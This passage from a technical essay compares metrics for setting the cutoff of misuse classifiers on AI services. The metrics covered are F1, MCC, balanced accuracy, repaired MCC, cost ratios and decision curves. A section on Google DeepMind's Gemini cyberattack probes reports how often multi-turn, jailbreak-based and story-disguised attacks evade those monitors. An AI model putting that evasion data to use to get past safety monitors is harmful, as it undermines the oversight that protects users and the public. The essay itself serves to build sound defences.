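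Under the two approximations, MCC's cutoff is higher than F1's when q is less than π(1 − r), meaning there are fewer false alarms than misses. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the F1-maximising cutoff in the running example produces 53 false alarms and 81 misses per million requests, so the MCC-maximising cutoff is higher. The table uses Holzmann and Klar's cutoffs for means three standard deviations apart.

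| Base rate | δ for F1 | Recall | δ for MCC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 81% | 6.9 | 80% |
| 1% | 46 | 59% | 56 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 258 | 36% | 395 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1,244 | 19% | 2,541 | 13% |
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 3.6% | 58,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 230,000 | 0.5% | 172,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 2,000,000 | 0.04% | 178,000 | 0.6% |

As harm becomes rarer, MCC's cutoff levels off while F1's keeps getting stricter. MCC becomes the more lenient of the two only at a base rate somewhere below one harmful request in ten million, where both rules miss about 99% of the harm.

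### MCC's limit, and why it is little comfort

If the cutoff stays fixed while harm gets rarer, nearly all flags end up false, so the flag rate g approaches q. MCC then approaches

√π × (r − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

The factor √π shrinks MCC by the same proportion at every cutoff, so it doesn't affect which cutoff is best, and the rest of the expression doesn't contain π. The best δ therefore settles at (r + q − 2rq) / (2q(1 − q)), which is about half of r/q when there are few false alarms.

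F1's cutoff keeps rising as the base rate falls because r/q, the likelihood ratio of the flagged requests as a group, is always above the ratio at the cutoff. MCC's cutoff stops rising once the group's ratio is only about twice the ratio at the cutoff. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow normal curves of equal spread, MCC's cutoff does stop rising, but for a good detector it stops at a very high value.

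| Distance between the means | How often a harmful request outscores a benign one | Limit of δ | Cutoff's height above the harmful mean | Recall | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 2.6 | 0.4 | 33% | 7.4% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 10.5 | 0.8 | 21% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 110 | 1.4 | 9% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 98% | 178,000 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 1 in 60 million |

Better detectors catch fewer harmful requests at their MCC-maximising cutoffs. The choice of cutoff causes this. The detector in the last row would catch 94% of harmful requests if it flagged 7.4% of benign ones, as the detector in the first row does.

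A good detector gets near its limit only at unrealistically low base rates, but the reversal appears at realistic ones. When 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, recall at the MCC-maximising cutoff is 33% for means one standard deviation apart, 10% for two, 13% for three and 43% for four. A team that replaced a poor classifier (one standard deviation) with a much better one (three) and retuned for MCC could see its recall fall from 33% to 13%, while its false alarms fell from about 74,000 per million requests to 19. The team might well prefer that trade-off, but it would have got it by maximising MCC, without anyone choosing it.

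MCC's best cutoff has a finite limit when scores follow normal curves, but not for every score distribution. Suppose that both groups' scores have exponential tails, and that benign scores thin out three times as fast as harmful ones. The likelihood ratio for all cases above the cutoff is then three times the ratio at the cutoff, wherever the cutoff is. MCC's cutoff can settle only where that multiple is two, so it keeps rising as harm gets rarer, and recall goes to zero, as with F1. The simulations in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* show that MCC's limit may help little in practice. Between base rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, in the setting labelled moderate, the best raw cutoff for MCC ranged from 0.53 to 0.99, while the one for F1 went from about 0.55 to about 0.99.

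### Balanced accuracy, kappa and F-beta

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign requests left unflagged. A one-point change in either changes the average by the same amount, so the best δ is 1 at every base rate and for every detector. Koyejo and colleagues note that this cutoff equals the base rate π on the probability scale, so the rule flags every request that is more likely to be harmful than the average request.

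In the running example, δ = 1 corresponds to a raw score of 1.5. Recall at that cutoff stays at 93%, but the rule also flags 6.7% of benign traffic. With 100 harmful requests in a million, it catches 93 of them along with about 66,800 benign ones, so about one flag in 720 is correct. Informedness, also called Youden's J, is r − q. It rises and falls with balanced accuracy, so it leads to the same cutoff.

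Baygin and colleagues classify both as unaffected by the base rate, which is useful for comparing detectors across test sets but less useful for setting a cutoff. Holzmann and Klar doubt that anyone should want a cutoff that ignores the base rate completely. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that balanced accuracy weights each error in inverse proportion to the frequency of its true class. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms.

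Cohen's kappa measures how far the flags agree with the true labels beyond what chance would produce. Its cutoffs are almost the same as F1's: 46.2 against 45.8 in the running example when 1% of requests are harmful, and 259 against 258 at 0.1%. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) shows why. It expresses many metrics as the share of outcomes that are correct, after giving each of the four outcomes a weight. F1 gives a true positive a weight of 1, each kind of error a half, and a true negative 0. At a fixed base rate, kappa ranks classifiers in the same order as a score that also gives each error a half, but gives a true negative a weight that shrinks with the square of the base rate. When 1% of requests are harmful, that weight is only about 1 in 10,000, so kappa ranks classifiers almost exactly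 as F1 does.

The previous section showed that a larger β helps only a little. The reason is in the formula for F-beta's best δ:

(1 − π)r / (β²π + (1 − π)q).

Because β² multiplies π, its influence at a fixed cutoff disappears as harm gets rarer, leaving r/q, as for F1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, recall in the running example is 24% with β = 1.5, 19% with F1 and 12% with β = 0.5.

### Adding a constant

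MCC divides by √(g(1 − g)), which gets very small when the classifier flags very little, so a cutoff that flags almost nothing can score well despite its low recall. Holzmann and Klar's repair adds a constant, d, so that the divisor becomes √(d + g(1 − g)) and can't fall below √d. They also rescale the result so that perfect flagging still scores 1. Rescaling doesn't change which cutoff is best.

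With the constant in place, the best cutoff can never exceed

δ = (1 + 2d) / (2d) = 1 + 1/(2d),

so d = 0.1 gives a ceiling of 6. The proof is short. The constant adds 2d to the top and to the bottom of the formula for MCC's δ. Without it, the top is never more than 1, while the bottom can be as close to zero as you like, which is why δ has no ceiling. With it, the top is at most 1 + 2d and the bottom is at least 2d.

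This ceiling holds for any detector and any base rate up to one half, so recall is at least the share of harmful requests with a likelihood ratio above the ceiling. With a ceiling of 6, that share is 82% in the running example and 10% when the means are only one standard deviation apart. If no harmful request reaches 6, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Holzmann and Klar also tried the repair on heavy-tailed and skewed scores, and δ stayed below 6.

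F1 has a similar problem because it divides by the number of harmful requests plus the number of flags, and both can become tiny shares of the traffic. If this sum is measured as a share of all requests, adding a constant d₀ to it limits δ to 1/d₀, so d₀ = 1/6 also gives a ceiling of 6. Repairing kappa with a constant of 0.2 gives the same ceiling.

Here is each rule applied to the running example, with a million requests of which 100 are harmful.

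| Metric maximised | δ | Raw cutoff | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 2,541 | 4.11 | 13 | 19 | 41% |
| F1 | 1,244 | 3.88 | 19 | 53 | 26% |
| Repaired MCC, d = 0.01 | 22 | 2.53 | 68 | 5,600 | 1.2% |
| Repaired F1, d₀ = 1/6 | 4.4 | 2.00 | 84 | 22,900 | 0.4% |
| Repaired MCC, d = 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.98 | 85 | 24,100 | 0.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 1.50 | 93 | 66,800 | 0.1% |

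When the constant d is 0, the repaired metric is MCC. As d grows without limit, the metric approaches r − q, which gives the same cutoff as balanced accuracy.

### The repair on credit data

Holzmann and Klar tested the repair on the loan records described in the previous section, where 6.7% of borrowers had fallen seriously behind, and on the thinned version, where 1.4% had. The table compares MCC with the repaired MCC at d = 0.1 on borrowers held back from training.

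| Classifier | Metric maximised | Recall at 6.7% | Recall at 1.4% | False positive rate at 6.7% | False positive rate at 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MCC | 29% | 20% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Logistic regression | Repaired MCC | 38% | 32% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| Random forest | MCC | 54% | 25% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| Random forest | Repaired MCC | 67% | 62% | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| Gradient boosting | MCC | 48% | 12% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
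| Gradient boosting | Repaired MCC | 65% | 55% | 10.6% | 7.2% |

The repair works as intended. In the thinned data, the random forest loses more than half of its recall under MCC but only five points under the repaired version. The repaired rule catches two and a half times as many bad loans as MCC does, but it also raises more than five times as many false alarms, and precision falls from about 16% to 8%. The base rate here, 1.4%, is still high compared with the rates in the running example, where fewer than one flag in 200 is correct with the same constant.

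Limiting δ also makes the cutoff steadier when positives are few. Holzmann and Klar simulated many samples of 2,000 cases, each with about 50 positives (2.5%). The best δ for MCC averaged 16 with a standard deviation of 10, while the best δ for the repaired version averaged 2.9 with a standard deviation of 1.3. MCC needed samples four times as large for its best δ to become as steady relative to its average. With only a dozen positives, both cutoffs were too erratic to rely on.

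### Who chooses the constant?

The mathematics does not determine d. In the running example, raising d from 0.01 to 0.1 catches 17 more harmful requests but adds 18,500 false alarms. Whoever sets d decides whether that is worthwhile, and so in effect chooses a cost ratio without stating it. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a ceiling of 6 on δ implies that one miss is at least as bad as about 1,670 false alarms (the next section derives such figures). At 1 in 100,000, the same ceiling implies about 16,700, even though a missed request does no more damage.

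Holzmann and Klar are open about this choice, and recommend trying several values of d and plotting the recall, false positive rate and precision that each one produces. But an operator who has those plots can pick a point on them directly, without using d.

The repair is most useful where software maximises a single number without human supervision, for example to choose among hundreds of candidate models or retune a cutoff every night, because it prevents the collapse that F1 and MCC allow. Like the repaired metric, F1 and MCC weigh misses against false alarms, but their weighting changes with the traffic. The repaired metric's weighting is a written constant, which is at least easier to question. However, the metric gives a good reason to prefer a particular cutoff only if there is a good reason for the constant.

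### The dispute over MCC

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that accuracy and F1 can make a classifier look far too good on imbalanced data, while MCC is high only if the classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, summarise this line of work as advice to use MCC first in most studies, since an MCC of 0.9 implies that accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 are all very high. According to *SoftMCC* (2026), a 2019 review by Luque and colleagues also favoured MCC where errors matter as well as successes.

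The argument for MCC over F1 is strongest when true negatives are scarce. This is the case at one end of the example from Baygin and colleagues in the first section, where MCC is plainly the better metric. Misuse detection produces many true negatives, so MCC's main advantage over F1 mostly disappears.

Ferrer objects to MCC even for grading classifiers. In the formula above, MCC is r − q multiplied by a factor that grows as the flag rate moves away from one half. If two classifiers have the same r − q, the one whose flag rate is further from one half therefore has the higher MCC, and Ferrer sees nothing good or bad in that difference itself. One of Ferrer's examples has 500 cases of each class and three classifiers that each make 250 errors. The classifier that splits its errors evenly between the classes has an MCC of 0.50, while the two that make only one kind of error have 0.58.

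Another of Ferrer's examples is closer to misuse detection, with 100 positives among 1,000 cases. A classifier that misses half of the positives and raises no false alarms has an MCC of 0.69, as does one that finds every positive and raises 90 false alarms. If the positives were requests for help with a weapon, few safety teams would consider the two classifiers equally good.

The factor's penalty for a high flag rate has some justification when harm is rare, because a classifier that flags many cases must then have poor precision. But the factor also makes the cutoff drift with the base rate. Without it, only r − q is left, and the cutoff is fixed at δ = 1. Holzmann and Klar's constant works by damping the factor. The factor is therefore the source of both Ferrer's complaint about comparing classifiers and Holzmann and Klar's complaint about choosing cutoffs.

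The two sides are partly answering different questions. Chicco and Jurman grade decisions that a classifier has already made, whereas Holzmann and Klar ask which decisions result from maximising a metric. Holzmann and Klar warn against judging metrics on ready-made tables of counts, because each metric has its own best cutoff and so produces its own table. MCC can be a fair way to compare finished classifiers on one test set and still be a poor way to set a cutoff for rare harm. Itaya and colleagues list MCC's dependence on the base rate as a drawback when comparing across test sets, and *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that MCC's reliance on a cutoff can make it unstable under extreme imbalance.

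Ferrer recommends replacing both MCC and F-beta with expected cost, the average cost of a classifier's errors when each kind of error is assigned a cost according to how bad it is. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) gives the same advice.

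## Setting the cutoff from the costs of errors

F1 and MCC weigh misses against false alarms without anyone having said how bad either is. An operator can instead state the weighting first, as a cost ratio R, and derive the cutoff from it. R is the cost of one missed harmful request divided by the cost of one wrongly flagged benign request. An operator with R = 100 would accept up to 100 false alarms to stop one harmful request. But unless R grows as harm gets rarer, recall collapses under this rule too, and eventually faster than under F1.

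### The cost rule

Suppose a request has a calibrated probability p of being harmful, and count costs in units of one false alarm. Leaving the request alone costs pR on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when pR exceeds 1 − p, which means when

p > 1 / (1 + R).

On the likelihood-ratio scale, the same cutoff is

δ = (1 − π) / (πR).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, started from a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, since correct decisions can cost something too. Only one number from that table affects the decision, and it is a slightly more general R:

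R = (cost of missing a harmful request − cost of catching it) / (cost of flagging a benign request − cost of letting it through).

So R depends on how much damage a flag prevents. If half the people whose requests are refused get the same help elsewhere, R is half what it would be if every refusal prevented the damage.

All four costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan's example of this mistake is a public set of German loan data whose cost table assigns 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to refusing a bad one. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the customer is, so the two refusal costs should be equal. Because the cutoff depends only on differences between costs, it is 1/6 under both the faulty table and a corrected one. But the mistake changes the total costs, so it matters when comparing the cost of errors on two services with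 different traffic.

Under this rule, unlike under F1, a request with a 20% chance of being harmful gets the same treatment on every service with the same R, and nobody can move the cutoff by sending a flood of crude attacks. Costs can also differ from one request to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment of x dollars, it loses x if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it isn't. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. A misuse classifier with 14 categories of harm could likewise have a separate R for each category.

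The probability cutoff does not depend on the base rate, but the probabilities do, because they must be calibrated for live traffic. The likelihood-ratio cutoff, δ, depends on the base rate directly. When harm is rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so δ is almost exactly 1/(πR) and depends only on the product of π and R. An operator who overestimates the base rate tenfold therefore gets almost the same likelihood-ratio cutoff as one who overestimates R tenfold. Ferrer similarly shows that rescaled expected cost has a single free parameter, which is δ in the notation used here.

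Some developers try to build the costs into training by changing the mix of examples. Elkan showed that a classifier's default cutoff of 0.5 will act like 1/(1 + R) if they divide the number of benign training examples by R. With R = 1,000, that means discarding 999 of every 1,000 benign examples, or giving each one a thousandth of its weight. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the probabilities afterwards, because changing the mix has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn.

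### Fixed costs don't save recall

Here is the running example (two normal curves, three standard deviations apart) with R fixed at 10. The last column gives recall at the F1-maximising cutoff for comparison.

| Base rate | δ | Raw cutoff | Recall, R = 10 | False positive rate, R = 10 | Recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.46 | 94% | 7.1% | 81% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.26 | 77% | 1.2% | 59% |
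| 0.1% | 100 | 3.03 | 49% | 0.12% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% | 19% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 4.57 | 6% | 0.0002% | 9% |

As the base rate drops from 1% to 0.001%, recall falls by a factor of 13 under the cost rule and by a factor of about 7 under F1. With R fixed, δ rises tenfold each time harm gets ten times rarer. F1's cutoff rises more slowly because the Jaccard index in its formula shrinks as δ grows.

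If a miss really is only ten times as bad as a false alarm (R = 10), catching just a fifth of the harmful requests is the right policy at a base rate of 0.01%. At that rate, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, which together are as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The cutoff that was best at a base rate of 1% would still catch 77 of them, preventing harm equivalent to 770 false alarms, but it would raise about 11,800 false alarms. The operator would be better off with no classifier. Even the best cutoff reduces the total harm from misses and false alarms by only 14% compared with having no classifier.

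A classifier that answers only yes or no does worse. Under F1, the version of the running example that always flags raw scores above 2.5 keeps its recall of 69% however rare harm gets. Under the cost rule with R = 10, it should be switched off once the base rate drops below about 0.09%, because its false positives then cost more than the misses it prevents.

To keep recall up, R has to rise. At a base rate of 0.01%:

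| R | Probability cutoff | δ | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Benign requests flagged (of about a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1,000 | 21 | 72 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 49 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 77 | 11,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 93 | 66,800 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 99 | 232,000 |

The row for R = 1,000 has nearly the same δ as R = 10 had at a base rate of 1%, so recall is nearly the same too. Keeping recall constant requires raising R in proportion to 1/π.

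Whether that is reasonable depends on why harm is rare. Requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably rarer than requests for help with a scam, and also far worse, so a higher R for the rarer category makes sense. But if a service becomes popular and its benign traffic grows tenfold, the base rate falls by a factor of about ten while each harmful request does as much damage as before. This doesn't justify a higher R. With R unchanged, the cost rule accepts more misses because each catch now comes with ten times as many false alarms.

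### The cost ratio implied by each metric

The rule also works backwards. Any cutoff, however someone chose it, is the cheapest one for some value of R:

R = (1 − π) / (πδ).

This is the implied cost ratio. For F1, the probability cutoff is F*/2, and setting that equal to 1/(1 + R) gives

R = (2 − F*) / F*.

The table gives the implied ratios in the running example for the metrics of the last two sections.

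| Metric maximised | π = 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| F1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 11 | 20 |
| Repaired MCC, d = 0.1 | 3.1 | 25 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Balanced accuracy | 9 | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |

Kappa implies almost the same cost ratios as F1. When one request in 10,000 is harmful, maximising F1 amounts to treating a miss as eight times as bad as a false alarm, and maximising MCC amounts to treating it as four times as bad. I doubt that any safety team would deliberately choose either ratio for a serious category of misuse.

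F1's ratio rises as harm gets rarer, so F1 actually resists the collapse a little more than a fixed R does. Its fault is where the ratio comes from. F* depends on the detector and the traffic, and neither has anything to do with how much damage a harmful request can do. This is easiest to see by keeping the base rate at 0.01% and changing only the detector:

| Distance between the means | Implied cost ratio of F1 |
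|---|---|
| 1 | 530 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.6 |

A team that upgrades from the worst of these detectors to the best, retuning for F1 each time, cuts the weight it gives to a miss by a factor of 200. The flood of crude attacks described earlier also lowers the implied ratio, from 8 to 1.1.

Ferrer rewrites the F-score in a way that shows where the weighting comes from. For F1,

1 − F1 = (misses + false alarms) / (harmful requests + flagged requests).

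The numerator counts both kinds of error equally. The denominator grows with every flag, so if two classifiers make the same total number of errors, the one that flags more has the higher F1. This is why the implied ratio is above 1 for any detector that makes mistakes. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) proved that maximising an F-score is equivalent to minimising total cost for some pair of costs, but nobody can know those costs in advance. The paper's method trains classifiers for a range of costs and keeps the one with the highest F-score, so the relative cost of misses and false alarms is an output of the procedure.

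The same arithmetic shows what R a default cutoff implies. If scores are calibrated for live traffic, a cutoff of 0.5 implies R = 1, meaning that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If they are calibrated for a training mix that is half harmful, that cutoff corresponds to δ = 1 and, at a base rate of 0.01%, implies an R of about 10,000.

### The weights behind Google's Gemini probes

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their work informed the probes Google has put into production. They chose each probe's cutoff to minimise a weighted average of three error rates. The weights are 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the false positive rate on "hard negatives", which are benign security questions that resemble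 attacks. They explain the weights by saying that "true negatives" are very rare, by which they must mean real attacks, and that they want almost never to flag ordinary prompts but can accept occasionally flagging a hard negative.

The cutoff is chosen to minimise 50q + 5(1 − r), where q is the false positive rate and r is recall. The ratio of the weights, δ = 50/5 = 10, means that a one-point rise in the false positive rate counts as much as a ten-point fall in recall. Each rate is a share of its own group, so the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed attack depends on the base rate. That number is about 1,000 at a base rate of 0.01%, about 10 at 1%, and about 10,000 at 0.001%. In the data used to choose the cutoff, which held 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 attacks, it was 1.7.

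Putting weights on rates keeps δ fixed as the base rate changes, just as balanced accuracy does, so the Gemini probes avoid the drift that occurs with F1. However, the implied R then rises whenever attacks get rarer, whether or not they become more harmful.

An appendix gives the results of an earlier version in which misses had a weight of 1. That weight raises δ to 50 and lowers the implied R to 200 at a base rate of 0.01%. Kramár and colleagues changed it because the miss rate seemed extremely high. The table shows both versions for the probe they selected for further study.

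| Test set | Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | Flagged | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Benign security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Benign security conversations | Flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
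| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 26% | 39% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories by a model | Missed | 42% | 70% |
| All, weighted | Error | 2.64% | 0.88% |

The weighted errors in the two columns can't be meaningfully compared because they use different weights. The error in the last column is a third as large even though every kind of attack gets through more often. The ranking of the classifiers also depends on the weights. When Gemini 2.5 Flash itself classifies the prompts, it has no adjustable cutoff, so its error rates are the same under both weightings. Its weighted error is the lowest of all the classifiers tested when misses are weighted 5, at 2.04%, but several probes have a lower error than its 1.32% when misses are weighted 1.

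At the rates in the first results column, a classifier screening a million requests that included 100 short attacks would catch 91 of the attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 78 would be correct. This assumes that the ordinary test prompts, which were all about coding, resemble the rest of the traffic.

The weight of 2 on hard negatives did not affect the cutoff, because the data used to set it contained none. The weight affects only the final scores, where it may do the opposite of what was intended. If security questions make up 1% of benign traffic, a weight of 2 on their error rate equals 200 per unit of traffic, compared with about 50 for ordinary prompts. Each wrongly flagged security question then counts four times as much as a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt. It counts less, as the stated intention requires, only if hard negatives make up more than about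 4% of benign traffic.

For an automated search over probe designs, Kramár and colleagues used another formula, the largest of four weighted error rates: 200 times the overtriggering rate, 40 times the false positive rate on long prompts, 6.7 times the false positive rate on benign security prompts, and 4 times the share of attacks missed. This formula has no fixed cost ratio, because the best cutoff is where the two largest terms are equal. In the running example, if we keep only the terms weighted 200 and 4, they are equal at a raw score of 2.5, which implies an R of about 500 at a base rate of 0.01%. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on false positive rates (discussed in the next section), but found the jumps in the resulting metric confusing.

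### When nobody knows the costs

The usual objection to this approach is that nobody knows R. A wrongly refused user is annoyed and might leave. A missed harmful request might lead to nothing, or to a disaster with no precedent from which to estimate the harm. Maximising F1 can seem like a way to avoid making up a value for R.

Every cutoff implies a value of R, so declining to state one only hides it. People in medicine have argued about this for decades, because a doctor who acts on a risk score needs a cutoff too. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) argue that if a model puts a patient's risk of cancer at 40% and nobody can say whether that is high or low, the model can't guide a decision and there is no point in evaluating it.

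People who can't name a cost ratio can often answer a more concrete question. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, ask how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one aggressive prostate cancer. A doctor who says ten accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, so R is 9 and the cutoff is a 10% risk. They then ask for lower and upper limits on the cutoff. Their hypothetical urologist sees no case for a biopsy below a 5% risk, partly because the biopsy itself causes an infection about 4% of the time, and can't imagine many patients refusing one above 20%. These limits put R between 4 and 19.

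To estimate R, a misuse team could ask how many benign requests it would flag to catch one harmful one, but it should ask this only about requests right at the cutoff. In the running example, with R = 1,000 and a base rate of 0.01%, about one in 1,000 requests at the cutoff is harmful, compared with about one in 150 of all flagged requests. A manager who would accept at most 150 false alarms per catch across the whole queue has therefore described the cutoff for R = 1,000. Using 150 as R in the formula would make the cutoff much too strict.

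### Decision curves

With a range for R instead of a single value, the operator can check how each cutoff performs across it. The standard tool is the decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It plots net benefit,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives / R) / all requests,

against the probability cutoff 1/(1 + R). Dividing false positives by R converts them into the currency of true positives, much as a trader converts euros into dollars. The plot also includes the policies of flagging everything and flagging nothing, since a classifier that can't beat both isn't worth using.

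In the 2016 paper's example, 25 of 100 men have aggressive cancer. A blood marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 with cancer. At R = 9, biopsying every man has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 per 100 men, and biopsying only those with a positive marker has a net benefit of 22 − 50/9 = 16.4, so using the marker is slightly worse. At R = 4, the net benefits are 6.3 and 9.5, so the marker is clearly worth using, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before.

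Here is the running example in the same form, with 100 harmful requests in a million. The last five columns give net benefit per million requests, so a value of 65 is as good as catching 65 harmful requests with no false alarms.

| Raw cutoff | Caught | False alarms | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 10,000 | R = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.88 (maximises F1) | 19 | 53 | 14 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
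| 3.03 | 49 | 1,200 | −72 | 37 | 47 | 48 | 49 |
| 2.27 | 77 | 11,700 | −1,090 | −40 | 65 | 76 | 77 |
| 1.50 (maximises balanced accuracy) | 93 | 66,800 | −6,590 | −575 | 27 | 87 | 93 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 999,900 | −99,890 | −9,900 | −900 | 0 | 90 |

The F1 cutoff is the best of the five only at R = 10. It is never harmful, but from R = 1,000 upwards it loses most of the detector's possible benefit. A team that can agree only that R is between 1,000 and 10,000 can therefore rule out the F1 cutoff, and the cutoff of 2.27 would work fairly well at either end of that range.

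So the estimate of R needn't be exact. If the team sets the cutoff for R = 1,000 and the true value is 3,000, net benefit is 73 instead of the achievable 77, a loss of about 5%. If the true value is 300, net benefit is 38 instead of 50, a loss of about 25%. By comparison, choosing the cutoff that maximizes F1 when R is 1,000 loses 71% of the achievable benefit.

Medical decision curves usually cover cutoffs of several per cent. For rare misuse, an R between 100 and 100,000 corresponds to probability cutoffs between 1% and 0.001%. These would be crowded together at the left edge of a linear axis, so the plot needs a logarithmic one. The classifier's probabilities must also be accurate in this range. Ferrer prefers to divide the classifier's expected cost by that of the better of the two blanket policies, so a value above 1 means that the classifier has a higher expected cost than that policy.

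### Averaging over a range of costs

With a decision curve, the operator has to compare lines by eye. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) instead summarize a classifier's performance over a range of costs in a single number. They give a false alarm a cost of c and a miss a cost of 1 − c, so that c = 1/(1 + R), and the best cutoff on a calibrated probability is c itself. They start from an old result about the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Up to a constant factor, the score equals the expected cost of the classifier's errors averaged over every c from 0 to 1, with the cutoff always set to c.

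An average over every c is a poor fit for rare harm because half of it comes from values of c above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only about 1% comes from cost ratios above 100. Flores and colleagues therefore restrict the average to an interval from a to b that the user considers plausible. To calculate it, one replaces every probability below a with a and every one above b with b, computes the Brier score, subtracts the score that the true labels would get after the same replacements, and divides by b − a.

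They tested this on records of breast cancer risk. Guidelines differ on whether to recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of four models had been trained for a cutoff of 2%. It had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But for cutoffs between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with an average cost about 18% lower than theirs. The guidelines' cutoffs correspond to a range of R from only 32 to 59.

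For misuse, the plausible range of R might cover several powers of ten, so the choice of average matters. If R lies between 100 and 10,000, a uniform average over c puts about nine tenths of its weight on values of R below 1,000. Flores and colleagues also derive a bounded version of log loss that spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, giving 100 to 1,000 the same weight as 1,000 to 10,000. This version seems the better choice here. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) develops a similar score that averages over a range of base rates and allows for unequal costs. For rare harm, the uncertainties in π and R multiply, so if each is uncertain by a factor of ten, the best δ is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

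These methods are still uncommon. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers reported accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally (R = 1). Fewer than 15% used the Brier score.

### Catastrophic harm

For the bounded scores, Flores and colleagues hold the cost of a miss constant and let the cost of a false alarm vary. This assumption suits patients who agree about the value of survival but differ over side effects. It fits catastrophic misuse badly, because nobody knows the cost of a miss there.

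An operator who has to fix one cutoff now can minimize expected cost by using the average of the possible values of R, weighted by probability, because expected cost rises linearly with R. Unlikely extremes can dominate that average. Suppose R has a 99% chance of being 100 and a 1% chance of being a million. The average is about 10,000, which in the running example moves the cutoff so that it flags 6.7% of benign traffic instead of 0.12%.

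It helps to calculate R from its parts. In an invented example, wrongly refusing a user does $1 of damage, a catastrophe costs $10 billion, and one harmful request in ten million leads to a catastrophe that a refusal would have prevented. R is then 1,000. If the rate is one request in 100,000, R is 100,000, and the best cutoff flags 23% of benign traffic. The size of the catastrophe, how often a request leads to one, and how often a refusal stops it all matter equally. Vickers and colleagues give a medical example. If a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, only patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10% should take it. If the drug prevents 20%, the cutoff drops to 5%.

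Someone still has to estimate that chance of one in ten million, and two careful people could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. A difference that large matters in the decision table, where the cutoff of 1.50 is the best of the five at R = 10,000, but at R = 100 its false alarms outweigh its catches about seven times over. No method of averaging can show which person is right. When the rule calls for flagging a quarter of all traffic, the operator may also do better to change what a flag does, since a second automated check burdens a benign user far less than a refusal does (a later section covers systems with several stages).

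## Setting the cutoff from a limit on false alarms, misses or reviews

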